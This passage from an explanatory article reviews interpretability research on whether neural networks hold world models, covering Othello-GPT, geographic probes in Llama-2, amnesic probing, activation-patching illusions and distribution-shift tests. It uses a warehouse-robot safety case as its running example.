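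Nanda and colleagues' comparison with an untrained network is a weak test, because that probe got only 34 to 37 per cent of squares right, worse than always answering "empty" would have done in the earlier study. Garg's floor is more demanding. It uses a record of who placed each disc and when, as if no disc had ever flipped, and gets 80 per cent of squares right. The linear probe for colours scored 74 per cent in Garg's rerun, which is below the floor, so the moves alone can explain its success. The probe for "mine" and "yours" scored 99 per cent and covered 92 per cent of the distance from the floor to the ceiling. It beats the floor by reading the effect of the flips, which no simple summary of the moves contains and which the network had to compute. This is the clearest example in the literature of step 2 succeeding. Researchers have also changed Othello-GPT's moves by editing its internal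 representation of the board.

The finding extends beyond one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including versions of Llama-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99 per cent accuracy, using a method that needs no labelled boards. But Othello is an easy test case because the moves determine the board exactly, whereas a camera image of an aisle doesn't show who is standing behind a shelf.

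### Maps in language models

Gurnee and Tegmark studied ordinary language models rather than models trained on games. They gave the names of 39,585 places around the world to Llama-2, a family of open models from Meta, and trained linear probes to predict latitude and longitude from the activations at the end of each name. For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, *R*² was 0.91 for the world and 0.86 for places in the United States, but only 0.36 for New York City. Similar probes predicted when historical figures died, when songs, films and books came out, and when newspaper headlines appeared, with *R*² between 0.75 and 0.89. Probes with a hidden layer did little better than linear ones.

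Gurnee and Tegmark acknowledged that the model might represent only which country a place is in, as a separate yes-or-no feature for each country. The probe could then learn from its training data where each country lies and add the features up into a map, so the geography would be in the probe rather than the model. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) calculated that a predictor that always gave the average position of the places in a place's country would reach an *R*² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Both are higher than the 0.88 that probes reached on the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama-2.

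Gurnee and Tegmark tested their probe by leaving one country at a time out of its training. For each place, they measured error as the share of other places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was. A score of 0 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the place's country was left out of training. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong distance. They called this weak evidence that the model itself has spatial coordinates. When Barenholtz left out whole continents, predictions from both language models tested were worse than guessing the average position.

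In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) study embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model outputs to summarise a text. They use a handful of examples, rather than a trained probe, to define an axis, then rank other texts by their position along it. This recovers meaningful chronological and geographic order. So few examples leave little room to memorise where each country is, which means that most of the order must come from the embeddings.

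### Is it only word statistics?

Even if the network contains the map, the map may come from something simpler than a model of the world. People write about neighbouring places in similar words because the places share a climate, a language and institutions. A record of which words appear near each other might therefore contain a rough map of the world.

Barenholtz tested this on the same places as Gurnee and Tegmark. A static word vector is one fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words appear near a given word, with no further computation. Barenholtz averaged the vectors for the words in each place name, trained the same kind of probe on the averages, and got an *R*² between 0.50 and 0.59. Some of the clues were easy to recognise. The vectors for names of places farther east were closer to British spellings such as "organising", and those for places farther south were closer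 to "dengue".

A second test used vectors for whole Wikipedia articles, which distinguish places that share a name. These vectors scored 0.79, compared with about 0.9 for the smaller Llama-2. The language model was much more precise, with a median error of 758 kilometres compared with 2,448. Barenholtz concedes that the article vectors had an advantage because each was already matched to a specific place and because the list of places also came from Wikipedia.

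There is also a mathematical explanation of how such a map can arise. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, assume that the chance of two words appearing together depends only on how common each is and how far apart their meanings lie, for example in months or kilometres:

*P*ᵢⱼ = *P*ᵢ*P*ⱼ*C*(*d*ᵢⱼ).

Here *P*ᵢ and *P*ⱼ are the frequencies of the two words, *d*ᵢⱼ is the distance between them, and *C* is a function of distance. They proved that the word vectors for items evenly spaced on a cycle, such as the months, then consist of sine and cosine waves. The longest waves place the months on a circle. Years form a curved line instead, and a linear probe can recover the date by combining waves of different lengths.

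The predicted shapes matched those inside large language models. Much of the shape remained even when Karkada and colleagues removed every sentence that mentioned two months together, because many other words also vary with the season.

In defense of the original finding, Gurnee and Tegmark had already argued that earlier studies of word vectors covered only a few hundred well-known cities and found fairly weak correlations. Barenholtz's larger test weakens that defense but also provides a better one. After Barenholtz removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear function of the country could predict, a new probe could still order places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. When Barenholtz also removed what the word vectors could predict, the correlations were still 0.46 and 0.39. So the model represents some geography within countries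 that these word vectors don't explain, though richer word statistics might.

A map learned from word statistics can still meet the "learned" condition, although Li, Viégas and Wattenberg say that more work is needed before anyone can claim that the model's geography does. When the model reads "Fenway Park", its input is a string of letters, not a table of word statistics, so the relevant baseline is how well letters alone predict location. Garg found that letter sequences predict the coordinates of places around the world with an *R*² of 0.61, presumably because spelling reflects language. The published probes close 63 to 77 per cent of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score. That improvement has to come from what the model absorbed in training, even if it absorbed only word statistics. Within New York City, however, letters explain most of the result, reaching 0.33 against only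 0.36 for the largest model.

The origin of a representation matters to a safety case because it suggests where the representation will fail. A map built from word associations is likely to put a place in the wrong region if its name and the words that usually appear near it suggest that region. Barenholtz recommends testing such cases.

The same question arises for newer models. In 2026 Sofroniew and colleagues reported that the activations of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 predict what a character in a story is feeling, even when the story was written under instructions not to name the emotion. The original stories are not public, so Barenholtz tested averaged word vectors on stories that another researcher had generated from the same instructions. The vectors identified the right emotion out of twelve in 41 to 51 per cent of the stories, compared with about 8 per cent for guessing. A story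 that avoids the word "grief" can still contain the vocabulary that goes with it. The comparison leaves open whether Claude represents more than that vocabulary, and it does not address Sofroniew and colleagues' evidence that these representations affect Claude's behaviour.

### Tracking a situation described in the prompt

A model can store a city's location once, but a robot, or a language model reading about a particular room, has to keep track of things that change. In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) gave a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama-3.2 short descriptions such as "The cup is above the table", using 61 objects and six spatial relations. Linear probes recovered the relations almost perfectly.

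When Tehenan and colleagues kept only the three directions in which the activations varied most, the patterns for "above" and "below" pointed in nearly opposite directions. The pattern for "diagonally above and left" was within 1 degree of the sum of the patterns for "above" and "left", and the average difference across four such combinations was 6 degrees. In the full activations, the average was 67 degrees, so this arrangement describes only a small part of what the model computes about these sentences.

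The near-perfect probe scores are weak evidence because the prompt states the relation in words. A program that searched for the word "above" would score as well, so the result fails the "learned" condition. A harder test would be to say that the cup is above the table and the book is to the left of the cup, and then probe for the book's position relative to the table.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as it navigates grids of up to 15 by 15 cells. The probes use activations from a middle layer, taken before the model starts to reason in writing, to reconstruct a map of the agent, the goal and the walls. Because the prompt shows the whole grid, such a map can show that the model retains the layout, but not that it inferred anything hidden.

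In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), researchers gave off-the-shelf language models long sequences of symbols from a process that switches between hidden states. An observer who sees only the symbols can at best assign a probability to each hidden state. Together, these probabilities are called a belief state. After 15,000 tokens of a sequence, the researchers fitted linear probes to the activations at 1,000 positions and tested them on 4,000 others. The probes could recover the belief states.

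A language model has to estimate the probability of each possible next symbol, and the most obvious shortcut here is that those estimates may reveal the belief state without any separate representation of it. The researchers therefore checked whether the activations carried more information about the belief state than the next-symbol probabilities did. For one process, called Mess3, it can be proved that a linear probe will find no difference, and the researchers found none. This result gives more reason to trust the method when it does find a difference.

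## Does the model use what a probe can read?

Suppose the warehouse engineers' probe for "person in the path" works on new clips, beats every shortcut they can think of, and scores far better than a probe on an untrained network. They can be fairly sure that the network computes the variable. But the motor commands may not depend on it, and if they don't, computing it doesn't make the robot safer.

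### Information that no later layer reads

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg describe the simplest way a probe could find a world model that the network doesn't use. In their example, one part of a layer's activations contains the world model, but the rest of the network takes its input only from the other part. A probe trained on all the activations will find the world model, yet deleting it would not change the network's output. They think this could easily happen in practice, because some weighted sum of a large layer's activations is likely to match a simple fact about the world, whether or not any later layer computes that sum.

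Networks also produce information as a by-product. A network that estimates the distance to the nearest obstacle has to process the obstacle's outline. Because people and boxes have different outlines, the network's activations might distinguish them even if only the distance affects the motors. OmniVLA, the model that steers mobile robots, was in a similar position before its retraining. Information can also remain in later layers after earlier layers have used it.

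Researchers can test whether the model uses a variable by erasing it, pushing the activations towards a different value of it, or swapping in activations from another input. These experiments support different conclusions and can mislead in different ways.

### Erasing a variable

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased grammatical information from BERT, a language model from 2018 that predicts missing words. They began by training a linear probe to read, for example, each word's part of speech from BERT's last layer of activations. If the probe's weights form a matrix *W*, its output depends on the activations *h* only through the product *Wh*. They then replaced *h* with *Ph*, where *P* is a projection that removes every direction the probe uses, so that

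*WPh* = 0

for every input. A new probe might still find the part of speech in other directions, so they repeated the process until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the commonest label. Finally, they passed the edited activations to the part of BERT that predicts the word.

Any large cut might damage the predictions, so they also removed the same number of random directions and compared the results. Before any erasure, BERT got about 94 per cent of words right. (The figure is so high because BERT could see the words it was predicting.)

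| Property erased | Probe accuracy (guessing the commonest label) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 89.5% (13.2%) | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
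| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% (58.5%) | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The probes read phrase boundaries well, but erasing the boundaries did not hurt the model's performance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance was only 0.085. Six properties are too few to establish a general rule, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a model doesn't necessarily use a property that a probe can read well.

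Removing random directions for comparison shows how much damage comes simply from erasing that many dimensions. Erasing grammatical relations, such as subject and object, cut BERT's word accuracy to 7 per cent, but it removed 738 of the model's 768 dimensions, and removing 738 random directions did almost as much damage. The drop is therefore weak evidence that BERT relies on grammatical relations. The evidence for broad parts of speech is much better, because erasing them lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points, while random removal lowered it by fewer than 5.

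Elazar and colleagues also checked whether they had erased more than they intended. They gave BERT the true labels back as an extra input and retrained the word predictor. Accuracy returned to 93 per cent when they restored detailed parts of speech, but reached only 74 per cent when they restored grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations had destroyed other information too.

The results also depended on whether BERT could see the word it was predicting. When the researchers hid the words, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent, while random removal lowered it to 57.3. So BERT apparently makes slight use of phrase boundaries when the word is hidden, and none when it is visible.

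If erasing a variable does more damage than a random erasure of the same size, and restoring the variable repairs the damage, then the later layers depended on it. A null result is harder to interpret. It covers only the layers after the erasure, and in BERT, earlier layers may already have used the phrase boundaries. The method also removes only what a linear probe can find, so if several layers follow the erasure, they might recover the variable from a more complicated pattern that remains.

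### Editing the Othello board

A drop in accuracy is imprecise evidence, because a network can get worse in many ways. Changing a variable's value and getting the exact output predicted beforehand is more convincing. Othello suits this test because the rules determine which moves would be legal on an altered board.

Li and colleagues chose one disc in each of 1,000 positions. They adjusted Othello-GPT's activations in small steps until their probe's output showed the opposite colour on that square and the intended state everywhere else. Then they let the network finish its computation. They compared the network's *N* most probable moves with the *N* legal moves on the edited board, counting each illegal move included and each legal move missed as an error. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it.

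A second set of 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can produce. Errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The network could not have memorised the right moves for these boards, because none of its training games reached them.

When Li and colleagues changed a disc at only one layer, the next layer often changed it back, because that layer also used information about the board that the edit had not touched. So they repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth onwards.

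Nanda and colleagues got the same effect more simply. Once they knew that the network represents discs as "mine" or "yours", they could take the direction *p* that their linear probe had learned for "mine" and add a multiple of it to the activations *x* at each layer:

*x′* = *x* + *αp*.

This reduced the errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Adding the direction for "empty", to represent the square as never played on, reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02.

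Li and colleagues also tested whether the edits had effects where they should not. They changed the represented state of each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the network's top move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares that affected this probability were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In another copy, trained on championship games, many other squares also affected it, as one would expect if that copy had learned to predict good moves, which depend on the whole board.

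This is about as clear as evidence of use gets. By contrast, Yuan and Søgaard found only that the board layout is present in seven other language models.

Even so, the board representation does not explain everything Othello-GPT does. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which their probe got all 64 squares right and the earliest at which the network's provisional output contained exactly the legal moves. From about the middle of the game, the legal moves sometimes appeared first, and this became more common towards the end. Perhaps a simpler rule is enough when few squares are empty. Yet editing the board representation in 1,000 endgames still changed the moves as predicted, with an average of 0.11 errors. An edit can therefore control the output even when the network may have another way of reaching it, so a successful edit does not show that the output depends only on the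 edited representation.

### Directions that can be read but not pushed

Othello-GPT is a small network that does only one task. *Lagged Coupling* (Xun, 2026) tested whether directions found by probes can also be used to change the outputs of ordinary language models. Xun used six sizes of Pythia, a family of models that the non-profit EleutherAI released in 2023, ranging from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Each size was tested at eight checkpoints, which are copies saved at different stages of training. The tasks had short answers, and in some, a distracting cue or a habit from training competed with the right answer.

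For each prompt, Xun measured the margin *s*, which is the model's score for the correct answer minus its highest score for any other. The edit added the probe's direction, scaled to length one, to the activations at one place in the network. The effect *e* is the average change in *s*. On its own this number means little, since any disturbance of the activations might shift the margin a bit. Xun therefore made edits of the same length at the same place along random directions, and calculated

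*z* = (*e* − *μ*) / *σ*,

where *μ* and *σ* are the average and standard deviation of the random edits' effects. Suppose the random edits change the margin by 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.01, and the probe's direction changes it by 0.015. Then *z* is 1.5. Xun treated anything between −2 and 2 as no different from a random edit.

The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.990 at every model size from the first checkpoint onwards. But in 43 of the 48 combinations of model and checkpoint, pushing along the probe's direction had no more effect than pushing in a random one. In four of the other five, all within the first 2,000 of 143,000 training steps, pushing along the probe's direction moved the model away from the right answer. The only positive result came from the largest model at step 8,000 and had disappeared by step 16,000. About two of 48 results would fall outside the range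 expected from random directions by chance, so the positive one deserves little weight. Xun makes no claim about it, but argues that chance would rarely produce four negative results so close together.

At the first checkpoint, the 12-billion-parameter model's answer scores on the tasks had an AUROC of 0.524, barely better than guessing. By the end of training, the AUROC was 0.909. The model had learned to give the answer and the probe could read it, but the probe's direction still gave no control over the model's output.

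Xun concludes that probes are good for reading a network's internal state but poor for changing its behavior, and warns that a safety case built on probe accuracy alone would measure whether information can be read from the network while claiming that the network uses it. For the warehouse robot, an accurate probe is enough if a separate guard reads the network's activations and applies the brakes itself, but an argument that the network will stop the robot needs evidence that the network uses the variable the probe reads.

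The study has serious limits. It has a single author, its tasks are narrow, and its models are old and small by current standards. A repeat on two sizes of another model family, OLMo-2, gave results in the same direction, but under the rules Xun set in advance it counts only as weak support. The first checkpoint came after 1,000 training steps, so there is no untrained network for comparison. The probe score was already high at that point, which may mean the wording of the prompts revealed the answer.

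The edit may also have been too small. At the end of training, the largest model's activations typically had a component of 2.16 along the probe's direction, so an edit of length one changed that component by less than half. Xun replies that none of the stronger edits tested had more effect. However, random edits in the two largest models typically moved the margin by about 0.03, nearly twice the largest effect of a length-one edit along a probe's direction in any model. A modest real effect in those two models could therefore have gone unnoticed.

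Xun also argues that the output depends less on these directions as models grow, because the effect of an edit stays tiny relative to the component already there. This inference is weak because the component grew up to 57-fold during training while the edit stayed the same length, so the ratio would have shrunk even if each edit had kept its full effect.

Wang and colleagues used a gentler test in their study of how two of the same Pythia models learn 12 linguistic concepts. They calculated which tiny changes to the activations would most affect the model's prediction error, and what share of that sensitivity fell within the directions their probes used. They compared this share with *k*/*d*, the average share for *k* random directions out of *d*, and then subtracted the result of the same calculation for a control task with random labels. After the first few dozen training steps, the difference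 was positive in 90 per cent of their measurements on the 1-billion-parameter model. The directions that probes use therefore tend to matter more than random ones, at least for tiny changes. But for several concepts the sensitivity peaked early and then declined while the probe scores stayed high, so a probe score is a poor guide to how much the prediction depends on a concept.

### When the network uses a variable but the edit fails

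Even if an edit fails, the network may still use the variable. Xun tested only whether the best direction for reading a variable also works for editing it, and the directions for reading and editing can differ. A probe uses the weighted sum of activations that best separates the training examples, and that sum may include parts of the activations that later layers do not use.

The network may also store the information twice. Suppose the robot's network represents "person in the path" both in the middle of its image-processing layers and in a separate pathway that handles moving objects. The engineers erase the first copy, the robot stops anyway, and they wrongly conclude that the variable plays no part in stopping. The second copy may be inactive until the first is erased. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites work by McGrath and others showing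 that when researchers disable one component of a large language model, other components that normally do little can take over its job.

Later layers may also undo an edit, as they did in Othello-GPT. Xun edited each model at only one place, so this could explain some of the null results. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg note that in transformers, the design behind nearly all language models, every layer can read from and write to the same running list of activations for each token. So an effective edit may have to change several layers at once.

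Because of these possibilities, a failed intervention leaves step 3 of the warehouse argument unsupported rather than refuted. The engineers can look for a second copy or edit more layers, but they cannot rely on the probe score instead.

### Swapping activations between inputs

Erasing a variable or adding a direction can produce activations unlike any that the network computes by itself. Swapping avoids some of this problem by using activations from a real input. In an example from Makelov and colleagues, researchers run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store one component's activations. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", replacing that component's activations with the stored ones. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component helps retrieve a landmark's location.

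A whole component carries a lot of information, so researchers often swap only one direction. Let *v* be a direction of length one, and let *p*_A and *p*_B be the components along *v* of the activations for inputs A and B. The edited activations for B are

*h*_B + (*p*_A − *p*_B)*v*.

The components of the activations at right angles to *v* stay the same. The result mixes two real sets of activations, and there may be no actual input that produces that mixture. Makelov and colleagues use a network with three hidden units to show how this can go wrong.

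Their network takes a number *x* and computes the activations (*x*, 0, *x*). The output is twice the second activation plus the third, so it equals *x*. Only the third unit contributes to the output, because the first varies with the input but isn't connected to the output, and the second is connected but always zero.

On an input of 1, the network's activations are (1, 0, 1). Swapping in the value from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between the first two units changes them to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This direction isn't where the network keeps its input, although the output makes it look that way. The edit took the difference between the two inputs from the first unit and carried it into the second, which the network doesn't normally use, while the third unit still held 1.

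Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model, when it completed sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and then John handed a drink to". To find the right answer, Mary, the model keeps track of whether the repeated name came first or second. Makelov's team searched automatically for a direction carrying this information in one block of the eighth layer, although an earlier analysis by Kevin Wang and colleagues had found no significant role for that block. The search found such a direction, and swapping along it reduced the model's preference for the right name by 47 per cent.

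Two checks exposed the problem. First, at least three quarters of the dimensions in that block don't affect anything later, because the weights that carry the block's result onward cancel them out. Removing the inert part of a genuine direction should therefore make little difference, but it cut this direction's effect from 47 to 13.5 per cent. Second, when the researchers swapped the activations of the entire block, the model's preference for the right name rose slightly. They could even find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers.

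The same checks can also support the claim that a model uses a direction. Makelov and colleagues searched for one in the running list of activations that passes from the eighth layer to the ninth. Swapping along the direction they found reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 141 per cent, so on average the model came to prefer the wrong name. When they removed the part of the direction that the relevant later components cannot read, the reduction was still 128 per cent. Swapping all the activations at that point reduced the preference by 124 per cent. The three results are similar, as expected if the model passes on the position of the name in this way.

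They also found directions in a larger version of GPT-2 that made it put the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect disappeared when they removed the inert part of each direction. This may explain why, as Hase and others reported earlier, researchers can edit a fact successfully in layers that don't seem to store it.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) dispute this diagnosis in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They show that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition, so the test can reject good explanations. They attribute the cases found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues point out that rotating the toy network's coordinates makes the misleading direction the genuine one, which gives the reply some support. They answer that in a real model,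 such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components. An assessor can ask for the checks, which take little effort, without settling this dispute. Given Wu and colleagues' objection, a direction that fails the checks deserves further study before anyone dismisses it.

### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Some researchers test a whole algorithm rather than a single variable. They write down one that could solve the task, match its intermediate variables to parts of the network, and check whether intervening on a variable has the same effect as intervening on the matching part. If it does, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. For the sentence about Mary and John, the algorithm might store whether the names appear in the order ABAB or ABBA and use that to pick the answer.

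To carry out a swap, researchers transform the activations *h* with a reversible function *φ*, replace some of the resulting numbers with the corresponding numbers from another input, and transform the result back with *φ*⁻¹. They then count how often the network's output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap. In most studies *φ* is linear, in effect a rotation, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require that.

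Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without such a restriction the method shows nothing. For any network that solves a task and any algorithm for that task, some *φ* matches the two perfectly, provided a few conditions hold. The most important are that every layer keeps enough information to tell all inputs apart, and that at every layer some setting of the activations produces each possible output. Roughly, a flexible enough *φ* can identify both inputs from their activations, compute the algorithm's answer, and set the activations so that the network gives that answer. The mapping itself then carries out the algorithm, just as a powerful probe can perform a computation that is wrongly attributed to the network.

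The problem also arises in practice. Sutter and colleagues trained non-linear mappings between the names algorithm and Pythia models of several sizes. The mappings reached 100 per cent agreement on untrained models with random weights, and high agreement on trained models with 31 and 70 million parameters, which cannot do the task.

Interventions can still tell researchers quite a lot after this result, as long as they limit the mapping. The proof shows that a perfect mapping exists, but not that anybody could learn it from limited data or that it would work on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues tested their mappings on names that had not appeared in training, agreement was low. Linear mappings were also less likely to produce misleading agreement. On the 410-million-parameter model, they came close to perfect agreement only at the end of training, and their success roughly followed the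 model's own ability.

Sutter and colleagues are reluctant to recommend linear mappings in general, because researchers have found that networks encode some information non-linearly. The linear mappings also sometimes agreed with the algorithm more often than the model got the task right, which suggests that even linear mappings had partly learned the task themselves. Control tasks can help measure how much a mapping has learned. In 2024 Arora and others adapted Hewitt and Liang's check to interventions, so that a mapping gets credit only for what it achieves beyond its ability to fit arbitrary labels.

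### What a well-run intervention supports

An edit that makes the robot stop is weak evidence if almost any edit would make it stop. Engineers therefore also need to test whether an edit is selective, meaning that it changes the intended variable without changing others. (Hewitt and Liang instead use "selectivity" to mean the gap between a probe's real and control scores.) The robot should brake when engineers write "person in the path" into the activations for an empty aisle, but not when they write "shelf on the left" with an edit of the same size or make a random edit. The edit for a person should also leave the robot's estimate of its own speed unchanged.

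In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) ran tests of this kind on a network with 192 activations that predicts the motion of two colliding discs. They edited the activations once, along four directions, to represent a change in one disc's velocity. They let the network predict the next 12 steps without new observations, and compared the result with a simulation in which the disc really had the new velocity. The predicted motion matched the simulation closely enough to pass criteria that Liu and Chen had set beforehand. They used random edits and edits aimed at the wrong target as controls. The result also met their replication rule, which required success in at least two of three newly trained copies of the network.

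Edits to a disc's position failed the tests of selectivity, so Liu and Chen limit their claim to velocity edits of a certain size, in a certain range of physical states, at the moments they tested. They also decline to conclude that the network's picture of the world has only four dimensions, because the effect of the edit quickly spread to the rest of the activations. The experiment is small and artificial, but a safety case could make a claim of the same form.

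It also matters which outputs a test covers. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model causally complete if it determines everything the network outputs. They think this may be achievable for synthetic tasks such as modular arithmetic, but is unlikely for something like ChatGPT. Their weaker condition for a causal world model requires it to predict only the aspect of the output that interests the researchers. They write this as *h*(*f*₂(*z*)) = *φ*₂(*g*(*z*)), where *z* is the activations, *f*₂ is the rest of the network, *g* is the probe, *h* extracts the aspect of interest, and *φ*₂ predicts it from the world model. For the robot, *h* might indicate only whether the motor command is "brake". An intervention that passes this test would not show how hard the robot brakes, or whether a strong signal from another part of the network could override the braking.

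If the edits and all their controls come out as predicted, the engineers can write step 3 as a claim like this: "We tested 400 scenes recorded in aisles A to F in daylight, with people standing or walking. Changing the represented state from 'clear' to 'person in the path' changed the motor command to 'brake' in 392 of them. Edits of the same size to other variables did so in 3."

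## Does the representation hold up in new situations?

The engineers tested 400 daylight scenes, but the company plans to run the robot in every aisle, day and night, among people who kneel, crouch and carry boxes. A difference between test conditions and conditions of use is called a distribution shift. Step 4 of the warehouse argument is the claim that the representation remains reliable under this shift. More tests on similar scenes add little support for that claim, because a network can perform almost perfectly on familiar inputs and still have an internal picture that fails on unfamiliar ones.

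### A street map with impossible streets

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on directions for journeys between 4,580 intersections in Manhattan. Each training example gave a start, a destination and a list of turns, but no map. One transformer was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes under simulated traffic, and a third on random walks. All three nearly always predicted a legal next turn, and linear probes identified the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent for an untrained transformer.

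A model's legal next turns are weaker evidence that it has an internal map than they seem. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions. Two positions may differ only in what becomes possible many moves later, so a test has to look more than one move ahead.

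The researchers took pairs of routes that reached the same intersection and had the same destination, and checked whether the transformer allowed the same continuations after both. They also added detours by replacing some of the transformer's chosen turns with random legal ones.

| Training routes | Probe finds the intersection | Same place, same continuations | Valid journeys, no detours | Valid journeys, 10% of turns replaced | Valid journeys, 75% replaced |
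|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 10% | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Shortest, with traffic | 92% | 5% | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 50% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The map the researchers drew from the random-walk transformer's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional errors could not explain this, because correct routes with errors added at the same rate produced a map much closer to the real one.

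Yet the random-walk transformer coped well with detours even though it failed half of the tests on pairs of routes, so a map that is incoherent by this measure does not lead to failure in every task. The large difference in the table comes from the training data, since a transformer trained only on shortest routes has had almost no examples of a car off course. Training data also made the difference in Othello. The network trained on random games passed the tests, while the one trained on championship games failed them and broke down as soon as the researchers forced unusual moves, although the two had scored about equally on probes and legal moves. In MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding*, Vafa suggests that random play shows a network even the bad moves that champions avoid. A warehouse robot trained only on smooth demonstration runs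 would have the same gap in its training data as the transformers trained on shortest routes.

### Good orbits, bad gravity

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a transformer makes the transition from predicting where a planet will be, as Johannes Kepler could, to explaining its orbit, as Isaac Newton's laws did. Newton's laws also answered questions that Kepler's geometry could not, such as how strong the force on the planet is.

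They simulated 10 million planetary systems and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next positions of the planets. On new systems its *R*² was above 0.9999. They then applied a method they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some rules over others when a few examples fit many rules. Despite its name, the method does not read activations. It works as follows:

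1. Choose the world model to test for. Here the state consists of the planets' masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Create 100 small datasets, each pairing 100 inputs with outputs calculated from the state by a different simple rule.
3. Train a separate copy of the transformer on each dataset.
4. Give every copy the same new inputs, and see which inputs the copies treat alike.

If the transformer extrapolates from the Newtonian state, its copies should give similar answers for similar states, whichever rule they learned. The researchers compared the copies with an "oracle", a simple predictor that receives the true state. The transformer's answers often differed between similar states, and they were often similar even when the states were very different.

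Next they trained it to predict the force itself, which Newton's law gives as

*F* = *G m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²,

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. For our own solar system they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces, and the transformer predicted the rest poorly. They repeated the exercise with 10,000 simulated systems and used a program that searches for a formula to fit the predictions. On five samples of systems it returned five different formulas. One was *F* ∝ cos(cos(2.19*m*₁)), which does not depend on distance at all. From the oracle's predictions, the same program recovered Newton's law every time.

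The comparison favours the oracle because it was given each planet's mass. The transformer could not have worked out the mass from the orbit, since a planet's mass has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier star. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true force values from every test system in the training data, so that only distance varied within a system. The transformer also failed when they used two bodies of similar mass. The five formulas are weaker evidence that the transformer uses five different laws, because a search for formulas will also return different, meaningless ones when the predictions follow no simple law. Still, the transformer clearly failed to predict force, despite predicting position almost perfectly.

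In a small test, three language models from 2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) also made mostly poor force predictions. This result is weak evidence about current models, because the prompt did not say that the numbers were forces and developers have since released much stronger models.

### Enough of the board to list the legal moves

For Othello, the researchers gave each board a random label, 0 or 1. A transformer that generalises from the board should give the same label to every sequence of moves that leads to the same board, and it should be able to give different boards different labels. On a scale where 0 is uninformative and 1 is perfect, the transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A copy with no training on Othello games scored 0.71 and 0.84. Learning to play therefore did not improve either score, although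 the trained transformer's top move was legal 99.9 per cent of the time.

The network confused two boards more often when they had the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such networks group boards by legal moves and often recover only enough of the board to work out which moves are legal.

Other results in the same paper count against a strong reading of this. After training to judge which player had more discs, the transformer that had already learned Othello was right 95.6 per cent of the time, compared with 75.4 per cent for one starting from scratch. It had evidently learned something reusable about the board. Random labels are also a harsh test, because a network that represents the board square by square will tend to give similar answers for boards that differ by one disc, and the second score penalises it for that. Boards with the same legal moves probably look alike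 too, which could explain part of the confusion. The results are compatible with the earlier experiments in which editing the represented board changed the moves, because a representation can control the task a network was trained for without becoming the basis for whatever it learns next.

### Which changes made force appear

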